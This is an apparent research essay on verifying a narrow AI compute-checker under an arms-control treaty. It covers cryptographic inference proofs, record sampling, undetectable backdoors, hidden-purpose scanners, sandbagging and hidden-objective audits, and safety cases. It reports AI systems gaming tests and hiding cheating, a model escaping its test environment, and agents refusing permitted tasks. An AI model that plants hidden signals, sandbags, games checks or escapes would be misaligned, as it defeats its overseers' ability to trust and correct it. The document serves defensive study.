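| Hides the model's weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The times are only roughly comparable, because they come from different chips and the proofs cover different amounts of output. A Sable proof covers the whole reply. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the text, according to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve.

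Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices. If the compute checker handled 10,000 cases a year and each set of records fitted into 4,096 tokens, proving every answer would cost $640 a year. At 16,384 tokens per case, the longest text Solberg tested, it would cost under $3,000. Proving every answer is therefore affordable for a bounded system that answers rarely. But an AI company that proved every answer it gave customers would need dozens of times as much computing power as it uses now.

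The compute checker would also avoid some of Sable's limitations. Solberg warns that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, but the countries could publish the checker's weights from the start. Sable also needs a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. In the test with the 32-billion-parameter model, this version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The countries would have to test and approve the whole-number version itself, since the proof doesn't cover the original.

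The records are a bigger problem, because whoever checks a Sable proof has to know the model's input. The inspectorate could use such a proof to satisfy a review panel that was allowed to see the records, but not a rival country from which the developer wanted to hide them.

FlashProve's method of hiding weights also limits each commitment to 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes this limit and reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's calculations.

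Faster methods also check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a 7-billion-parameter model's calculations takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But the operator then reveals only the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole computation, and it has to disclose the weights on that path. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds 0.97% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to answer.

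All these figures are for models answering questions, but the cap applies to training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs of training and reports that one 512-token challenge takes 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, excluding the time to commit to its weights. Training uses far more than 512 tokens, so a developer could prove only scattered parts of a run.

### How many records to challenge

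Both reruns and proofs are too expensive to apply to everything, so inspectors have to sample. If a share p of the records is false and they challenge n records at random, then:

```
chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose 1% of the records are false. One challenge misses the false records with probability 0.99, and 300 challenges all miss them with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. The total number of records hardly affects this chance when it is large, so 300 challenges work almost as well for a billion records as for a million.

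| Challenges | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula holds only if the host cannot predict which records inspectors will challenge and every challenge to a false record exposes it. If inspectors recognised only half of the false records they examined, the chance that 300 challenges would expose at least one would fall from 95% to 78%.

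Even a small share of forbidden requests can be a large number. Cankaya imagines 200,000 AI chips handling 17 billion requests a day, while another 100 chips produce zkLLM proofs for 11,000 of those requests, chosen at random. If no proof failed that day, this would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That limit would still allow almost 5 million forbidden requests a day.

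Inspectors of a compute cap are much more likely to catch falsified records if they sample each data centre separately. If one of 10,000 data centres falsifies its records, challenging 300 records drawn from the whole world gives only a 3% chance of catching it. But a large secret training run would occupy a good part of a centre's time, so the developer would have to falsify many of that centre's records. If it falsified 10% of them, 30 challenges at that centre would expose the run 96% of the time.

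Even a modest chance of detection may deter a government that has to keep its cheating secret. A 3% chance each month amounts to a 31% chance over a year. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. A 31% chance might not deter a government that expects to gain a decisive military advantage.

By the same arithmetic, honest hosts would sometimes trigger false alarms. If faulty equipment spoiled one record in 1,000, a round of 300 challenges would have a 26% chance of finding at least one mismatch. With monthly rounds, an honest country would come under suspicion about three times a year. The countries would need to measure the normal rate of faults before the treaty took effect, and agree on how to investigate a mismatch before anyone calls it a violation.

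## Checking that the approved system does only its task

Attestation and reruns can confirm that the inspectorate is running the approved version of the compute checker. But that version may do something that nobody noticed when they approved it.

Member states can show fairly easily that the checker does its task by collecting cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. To show that it does nothing else, they would have to rule out every other behaviour on every possible input. Good results on the stated task do not help rule these out, as an experiment with image scanners demonstrated.

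### A scanner with a second purpose

Some EU proposals for scanning private messages, and similar ones in the UK, would have phones check pictures before an app encrypts and sends them. In the usual design, a trained network converts each picture into a short code, and the phone reports the picture if its code is close enough to the code of a picture on a list. Supporters stress that such a scanner has the limited task of finding copies of pictures already on the list.

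In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a supplier could add a second task. They trained ten ordinary scanners and ten that also looked for one particular person, a different one each time. They compared the two groups on pictures not used in training. The table gives median results.

| | Ordinary scanner | Scanner with a second purpose |
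|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Reported copies that were genuine | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the chosen person flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of other people recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per million ordinary pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |

Adding the second purpose took only one extra picture on the list, and an auditor would have mistaken that picture for an ordinary entry. One scanner could also look for all ten people at once, but it then flagged only 51.3% of their photographs.

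An auditor who tested the scanner on copied pictures would have found nothing wrong. A general test for face recognition would also have found nothing, since the scanner recognized almost nobody except its target. The network's internal activity looked much the same for pictures with and without faces. Jain and colleagues do not claim that the second purpose is undetectable. An auditor who tried photographs of the target would see it immediately, but would first need to know who the target was.

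This scanner can only flag a picture or leave it alone, which is an even narrower output than the compute checker's. That did not prevent the second task, because both tasks used the same two outputs. The scanner also raises almost 3,000 false alarms per million pictures, so a few extra flagged photographs of one person would hardly stand out.

### Random tests and rare inputs

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could try inputs at random. If a hidden behaviour appears on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, according to the formula for challenging records. A 95% chance would take about 3 billion tests. The checker in the earlier example handles 10,000 cases a year, so inspectors would need 300,000 years to collect that many real cases.

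A million tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the behaviour appears on fewer than about three in a million inputs of the kind tested. That would be reassuring if the fault were accidental, since accidental faults occur more or less at random. It is little evidence against a deliberate fault, because the developer under inspection supplies the records and can produce the rare input whenever it likes. If the secret signal were a particular choice of the last three digits in four reported figures, a random record would contain it one time in a trillion, but a developer who knew it could include it every time.

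### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a system's answer when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval program. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program always approves the loan. The bank tests the program on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

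They proved two results about such backdoors. One applies to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor who can submit inputs and read the answers, but cannot look inside the program, has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions give different answers.

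The other result holds even if the auditor has the network's weights and all its training data. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient test can tell the tampered network from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved this for two simple designs, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, but not for large language models.

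Both proofs assume that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems. Modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions, and nobody has proved them. The results show that an attacker could plant such a backdoor, but they are not evidence that any particular model has one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The backdoor works only if the model learns the secret rule from those labels. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the signal as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule in the same way. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard to install through training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of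 the rule both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both failed when the rule was mathematically hard.

The defender still needs examples of the signal, which might be available only after an attack. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply to someone who edits the weights directly or chooses the random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are any germs on them, a comparison it credits to Or Zamir.

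The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and has the program calculate 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, and then the sum of the two results. The program never receives the pair 20 and 30, so an attacker who sabotaged that sum gains nothing. The chance that at least one of the three steps goes wrong is still as high as 39%. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%.

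This works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks in which the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a short decision tree can do. The proofs rely on assumptions about the task but none about the suspect model. Nobody has such a formula for reading a messy log. The method would protect the compute checker's arithmetic, but an ordinary program can already do that arithmetic.

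### Auditors who search for a planted objective

Researchers have mostly studied detection in language models by experiment. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective and to deny it, and other teams try to discover what it is. In the best-known experiment, by Marks and colleagues (2025), the model exploited known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed.

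*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using 56 models built to have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings and had the suspect model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The suspect model was more likely to reveal what it had learned this way.

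The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and then had stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group.

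One of the 14 behaviours resembles a checker that favours one developer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this by talking to the model. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. Inspectors could not use this method on a finished checker that gives only three answers, so they would have to audit the underlying model before anyone added the output filter.

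The agent was allowed a generous ten guesses per attempt, and every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. It is also unclear how well the results apply to behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about auditing experiments in general, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training of this kind leaves clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

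### Reading the model's internal activity

Auditors with access to the weights can also examine what happens inside a model while it works. A common tool is the probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies lying.

So far these tools have helped less than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but none did as well overall as the best text-only tools. One tool, which breaks internal activity down into recognisable themes, did help in particular cases. On a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, it raised the agent's success from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly finds that activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, give auditing agents no clear advantage.

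Part of the problem is how the agents use the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheated on programming tests. The tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Better agents might follow up on such evidence.

Finding a pattern is also stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a probe can read a company's identity from the checker's internal activity, the checker has that information. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because it may be stored in a form the probe was not designed to detect.

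### Does a missing ability come back?

Retraining, which researchers use to test unlearning, can also expose an ability that a model has learned to hide. If the ability appears after only a little retraining, the model probably already had it.

Recent tests show how quickly unlearned abilities can return. In a small controlled experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a supposedly erased secret returned after one to three training steps, and a probe could read it from the edited model throughout. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that models unlearned with older methods regained their original scores on hazardous biology after 200 steps of training on Wikipedia text with no special connection to that subject. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) presents a method that slows the return. But after 100 steps of training on the removed subject, one model treated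 with it still scored 58.4%, compared with 64.5% for an older method, on a test where guessing gives 25%.

A slow return is harder to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes models that seemed to resist retraining only because the removal had left them unable to do much of anything. Auditors therefore need to test general ability as well. They also need a comparison, and *Position* (2026) recommends a model trained from the start without the removed material. Shilov and colleagues' model with deleted weights passed this stricter test for biology.

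The most worrying ability that the compute checker doesn't need is recognising companies from coded records. Inspectors could test for it by training a copy of the checker to name the company behind each record, then doing the same with a similar model that was never trained on text about the AI industry. If the copy learned much faster, the checker probably already contained information about what the companies' data centres look like.

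Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 hours of work without retraining, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging and missed one of the sandbaggers. After a further 80 hours with retraining, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

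Retraining was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers do this training without first trying to decide whether a model is sandbagging. They caution that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that hide an ability for their own reasons.

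The countries could finish the checker's training themselves, using some correctly answered cases. But training on other tasks did not restore the sandbaggers' performance, so these cases would have to resemble the ones the checker was failing on. If it overlooked forged logs from only one kind of data centre, examples from another kind might not help.

### Controlling how the system is trained

Preventing a backdoor may be easier than finding one. If the countries agree on a training program and a set of data, the kind of backdoor in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' second result could be planted only through the random numbers used in training. The researchers suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or that several parties could generate them together.

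For example, each country could choose a secret number and publish its hash, so that it can't change the number after seeing the others. Once every hash is public, the countries reveal their numbers and add them up. The total is unpredictable if even one country chose its number at random. Each country then runs the agreed program with that total as the random seed and checks that it gets the same weights.

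This would confirm that the agreed recipe produced the weights, but the recipe could be bad. For example, the data might contain mislabelled records that train the checker to trust one company. But everyone could examine the data, and access to the data helped the auditors in Marks and colleagues' experiment. Kaneko's result also makes it easier to reconstruct a backdoor that depends only on labels.

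A more serious limitation is that the countries would probably start from an existing language model, because training one from scratch is expensive. They would then control only the last stage of training, and the original developer could already have planted a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. The countries could realistically control the whole process only if a small model, trained from scratch on agreed data, were good enough for the task.

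### What can be proved

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do for a large system. The proofs so far mostly concern the components around a model or how the model was run.

| What someone can prove | For which systems | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer carries at most 1.58 bits | Any system with three possible outputs, counting timing and crashes | Whether the answer is true |
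| The system never takes a forbidden action | Agents whose actions all pass through fixed rules in ordinary code | Mistakes that the rules allow |
| A particular model produced the answer | Language models with up to 401 billion parameters | Whether that model has a hidden behaviour |
| A backdoor no longer affects the answer | Tasks close to certain simple formulas | Tasks such as reading documents |
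| Every input gets the right answer | Programs with an exact specification, or with few enough inputs to test them all | Tasks with no exact definition of a right answer |

The countries really want what the last row describes, and whether they can get it depends on how much the checker has to interpret. A form with only six digits has a million possible versions, so inspectors could test every one. A form with 20 four-digit figures has 10^80 versions, far too many to test. But if an ordinary program adds up the figures and compares the total with the cap, its programmers can prove that it does so correctly for every version.

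A language model that reads messy logs has no such specification, because nobody can define in advance the correct reading of every possible log. The countries could have the model only copy figures from the log into the form, with a note of where each one came from. Inspectors could then compare the figures with the log, so the countries would have to take less on trust.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also identified an obstacle to certifying finished networks. Their results imply that no efficient test can distinguish some backdoored networks from honest ones. An efficient test meant to certify that small changes to an input never change a network's answer must therefore either pass some backdoored networks or reject honest ones too. A proof could avoid this only if it used information about how the network was trained, or applied only to designs in which such backdoors are impossible.

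### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single check is enough, so the countries would need to explain how the checks fit together. Engineers do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965.

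Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims that such a case can make. The most relevant class for a bounded system is the capability-limited claim, which holds that a system is safe because of what it cannot do. Control-based claims rely on restrictions outside the model, and intrinsic claims rely on the model itself. A refusal that comes from a filter is control-based, whereas a refusal that the model learned in training is intrinsic. Applied to the compute checker, the classification looks like this:

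| Type of claim | What the countries would claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control-based: actuation | The checker cannot cut the power | Inspection of the wiring and software |
| Control-based: access | It reads only the records supplied | Inspection of the network, and attestation |
| Control-based: tools | It has no tools | The program's code |
| Control-based: form of input and output | It accepts one form and returns one of three answers | The filters' code |
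| Intrinsic: knowledge | It cannot recognise companies | The training data, and retraining tests |
| Intrinsic: goals | It has no aim of its own, such as helping one developer | Control of training, and audits |

The two kinds of claim need different arguments. Countries making a control-based claim may admit that the model could do harm without its restrictions, but they must then show that the restrictions work, that nobody will modify the system to get round them, and that nobody will steal the weights. The strongest intrinsic claim is that the model could not do serious harm however someone modified or used it. If that were true, theft would matter much less, but the claim is very difficult to support for a capable language model.

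A safety case is stronger if the system lacks the tool for a forbidden action than if it has the tool and has learned not to misuse it. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones when appearances were misleading. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of permitted tasks that looked risky. An agent without the tools for the forbidden actions could not have taken any of them, and would not have needed to be so cautious about everything else.

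More evidence helps only if the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose one audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours and another finds 50%. If their failures were unrelated, only 21% of the behaviours would escape both. But nearly every tool failed on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, so two audits would probably miss many of the same behaviours. Lee, Zhu and colleagues found that many safety cases do not state how independent their evidence is. A retraining test combined with joint control of the random numbers is probably better than two conversational audits, because someone who got past one check would still have to get past the other.

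A safety case also goes out of date. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that 105 mainly concerned behaviour, while only 14 concerned whether a system stays valid over time. An agent with a memory can change as it works, so a test at launch may be a poor guide to its behaviour a year later. The compute checker has no memory and its weights don't change, but the records will change as companies buy new chips. The countries would have to repeat the accuracy tests whenever that happened.

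### What three answers make unnecessary

The checker's narrow format would make this safety case much shorter than one for a chatbot. As long as the output filter works, the countries would not need to prove that the model contains no knowledge of weapons or cannot manipulate people. They also would not need to test whether the model would misuse tools, because it has no access to any.

The countries still need to look for hidden favouritism, which can do all its damage through approved answers, but the format makes it easier to define. Suppose every record has exactly one correct answer, and the checker always answers at the same time of day. A second task could then have an effect only by causing a wrong answer somewhere, because the records alone determine the correct output. The countries can therefore ask whether the checker is ever wrong, instead of whether it does anything else.

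That question is still difficult, for the same reasons that random tests are weak. But the countries could make a backdoor harder to use without finding it. They could round the reported figures before the model reads them, which would destroy a signal hidden in the last digits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a similar defence that adds random noise to the input. They warn that this defence works only if the defender knows roughly how large the hidden signal is, since an attacker who knows about the defence can choose a signal that survives it.

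Another precaution is to run every record through a second checker, trained by different people from a different base model. A signal that worked on one checker would probably not work on the other, and human inspectors would review any disagreement. This costs little at 10,000 cases a year. The second checker would be less effective if both base models had been trained on the same poisoned documents.

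Accuracy also helps inspectors detect a hidden purpose. The scanner's second purpose was easy to hide among thousands of false alarms, but if a checker raised only ten false alarms a year, inspectors could investigate each one. False answers of "within limit" are harder to notice because nobody complains about them, so inspectors would also need to audit a random sample of "within limit" answers.

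The answer "unclear" leaves the most room for a second task. In doubtful cases, a checker could return "unclear" for a favoured company and "over limit" for its rival, and inspectors might consider both answers reasonable. The countries could prevent some of this by listing the exact conditions for "unclear", such as a missing meter reading, and using an ordinary program to decide whether a record meets them.

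## How tools are widened into agents

The checks described so far apply to one version of the compute checker, but newer versions will soon follow. A supplier will offer a stronger model, or an inspector will want the checker to fetch a missing meter reading by itself. Capability creep is the gradual widening of what a system can do, and many writers on AI expect it to turn tools into agents eventually.

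The expectation that tools will be widened into agents conflates three claims: that agents are more useful than tools, that companies therefore build agents, and that the people who run a particular bounded system will widen it until it becomes an agent. Evidence for one of these claims may be poor evidence for the next. For example, computers have improved enormously since the 1970s, but nobody has turned the pocket calculator into an agent.

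### The cost of waiting for a person

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents outperform tools because they act without waiting for people and become more capable by choosing their own data and computation.

The argument about waiting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a program needs nine minutes to reach a decision and a person needs one minute to approve it. Removing the person makes the process about 11% faster. If a new version of the program needs only 5.4 seconds and the person still needs a minute, removing the person makes the process 12 times faster, which is a much stronger reason to remove them.

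A person can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. According to Branwen, from about 2007 wins increasingly resulted from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

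Branwen adds that users want results and only tolerate advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to be at the destination. He grants that laws and the fear of disasters may slow or stop the switch to agents in some fields, but he thinks the pressure to switch will always exist.

His main examples come from share trading, drone warfare and chess, where a faster or stronger rival wins. Speed matters less in treaty inspection, because the compute checker reports on finished training runs and a week of human review does little harm. That would change if the countries wanted to stop forbidden runs in progress. A 30-day review would let the developer finish half of a 60-day run, and somebody would soon propose cutting the power automatically based on the checker's answer.

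### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen considers his argument about intelligence the more important one. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 at which the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a distance ε. It can learn from a fixed set of evenly spaced examples, or it can choose each example after seeing the last and halve the remaining interval every time:

```
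fixed set of examples:     about 1/ε examples
choosing each example:     about log₂(1/ε) examples
```

For ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 examples compared with 10. Savings are rarely this large in real problems, but Branwen finds smaller ones at every level of machine learning, from deciding how long to think about a hard input to designing the network itself. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that no human game contained.

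He also offers a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, trains its Composer models partly on their interactions with real users. It also uses earlier versions to set up and verify the environments in which later versions train. LawZero's rule of consequence invariance would forbid training on users' reactions, so a developer who follows it gives up a source of improvement that competitors use.

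But Branwen uses "action" very broadly in this argument. The term covers attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words in its input more weight than others, and the choice of examples during training. Neither gives the finished system any new way to affect the world. The compute checker could use attention and still return only three answers. Inspectors could train its next version on the most instructive cases, such as those in which it put the probability of a violation close to 50%, while keeping their random audits.

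Branwen would answer that no sharp line separates a program from its surroundings, and that a program can do more when it controls more layers of those surroundings. He is probably right that a checker would make fewer mistakes if it could order its own meter readings. To keep the system bounded, the countries would have to accept somewhat lower accuracy, and each embarrassing mistake would make that choice harder to defend.

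### When the best plan is an agent

People bring about the widening in both of Branwen's arguments. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the counterfactual oracle, suggested in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own output might do it. His argument goes as follows:

1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, using only the resources that person controls.
2. The best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible.
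3. One of the resources is the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else the person has.
4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to run the AI as an agent with that goal.

The plan could also be less explicit. It could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copies its software into one. It could also just lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. Something like this last case can happen without any scheme. Branwen points out that when countless drivers obey a navigation app, its routes change the traffic, although the app controls no vehicles.

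Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier one of his about AI goals, and readers raised several objections. One objection was that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Another reader thought the danger begins only when a system can reason about changes to itself. According to a later reply, the argument certainly works in a toy example, though finding out how far it applies to real systems was a much longer project.

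The post gives no example of a real tool that proposed its own conversion into an agent. Its argument also depends on the system writing open-ended plans and having enough information about itself to include itself in them. The argument therefore applies to a planner that advises a government on how to prevent AI disasters, but hardly at all to the compute checker, which makes no proposals.

Training might also produce agency that developers didn't intend. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Users reported that it hid some of this cheating in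 other files. Another example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

These two cases show that training a model to succeed at long tasks can produce behaviour that nobody requested. In both, the developers had trained the model to solve hard problems and given it the means to act. The cases are therefore much weaker evidence about a system that learns only to match fixed audit results and has no tools to misuse.

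One reader of Armstrong's post asked how to keep people from adding agency to a tool when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". No one in the discussion gave an answer.

### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that broad ability need not come from an agent. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform a task. The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. If a hospital needs software to schedule operations, a development service builds it, and nobody has to run a single system that can do everything. In his account, agents are one kind of product these services can build, but progress does not depend on them.

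Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A very good translator needs broad knowledge of the world, because the right word often depends on what a text is about, but its task is still only to translate. Drexler concludes that developers can restrict a system's task without restricting its knowledge. His approach places more weight on the limits around the system than that of Bagiński and Shovelain, who want to leave dangerous abilities out.

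He also disputes the argument about waiting, arguing that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A trading firm can't have a person approve each trade, but it may take a month to decide which markets to enter, so an hour's meeting about that decision doesn't slow it down. By Amdahl's law, people should disappear from the fast, repeated steps and remain in the slow, rare ones, such as inspections under a compute treaty.

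Drexler acknowledges considerable risks. The services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and they could help people with bad intentions. He also thinks further study is needed of the conditions under which a collection of services would avoid behaving like an agent. His argument shows that developers could get broad ability from bounded parts, but not that they will keep those parts bounded once customers ask for shorter waits.

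### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak answers Branwen's second argument in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). Barak thinks language models can supply intelligence as a forklift supplies strength. A forklift driver can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no plans of its own. Developers use most of the computing power to train a model to predict the next word of existing text, which involves no action in the world. They then turn the model into a chatbot or an agent with a small amount of further training or instructions.

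Barak estimated that 99.9% of computing power went into prediction. He argued that this was nearly unavoidable, because a model that needs trillions of small adjustments can't stop after each one to act and wait for a reward. If he is right, many agents with different goals could run on the same predictor, which he considered more likely than a single dominant AI. He did not claim that tools would be as profitable as agents, and he accepted that people would build agents on top of predictors. A commenter replied that turning a predictor into an agent is very easy and that competition rewards doing so.

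His figure is out of date. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, training that model took more computing power after the prediction stage than during it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months the gains came from later training alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a general shift from ever larger prediction runs towards reinforcement learning.

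Spending more on reinforcement learning doesn't mean that most of a model's intelligence comes from it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* summarises an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning is very inefficient. Ord estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more of it to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing power when it answers. Epoch AI agrees with much of his case but considers the data on this point thin. Prediction also still matters, since Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a base model that predicts better gains more from reinforcement learning.

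So a weaker form of Barak's claim still holds. Agents depend heavily on a predictor trained on static data, but that predictor can now supply less than half of an agent's intelligence as Barak measured it, by computing power. This matters for bounded systems that need a strong base model, because developers have already trained many of the best available models to carry out long tasks. The compute checker could acquire an agent's skills just because its operator replaced an old model with a better one, even though nobody asked for those skills and the checker's task stayed the same.

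### General and specialised models

Buyers have a reason to keep a narrow system while it is the best at its task, but in mathematics that advantage lasted about a year. Two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that a medium-sized general model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 97% on AIME 25, a set of problems from an American school competition.

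Specialised and general models are more evenly matched in programming. Cursor built Composer 2.5 only for coding, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* places it third on an index of coding agents, first on one set of hard programming problems, and second on cost per task. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that a specialised cybersecurity model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat OpenAI's general GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

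Economic pressure therefore does not always favour breadth, since specialised models are often cheaper. But both of these examples are agents. Composer 2.5 also started as Kimi 2.5, a general model with public weights, which Cursor trained further on code. It is a narrow product, but it may still have the abilities it started with.

Fields such as protein structure and weather forecasting probably suit narrow systems better, because the data are measurements instead of text. Even there, a general agent can run AlphaFold as a tool without having to match it at predicting protein structures. A narrow system can thus remain unchanged and the best in its field while becoming part of a much more general system.

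### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft made an unusually clear promise to resist this widening. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who heads the company's AI division, announced a new team there. He wanted systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on autonomy, and expected them to be easier to contain and align than an unbounded superintelligence. His example was MAI-DxO, software that directs other models (an orchestrator). It scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal, while human doctors scored about 20% at most.

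The promise was loose from the start, because "tend towards" rules nothing out. The first of Suleyman's three applications was an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act and be productive, which is nearly the opposite of a single domain. He also acknowledged that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely.

| Announced in 2026 | Field | How it works |
|---|---|---|
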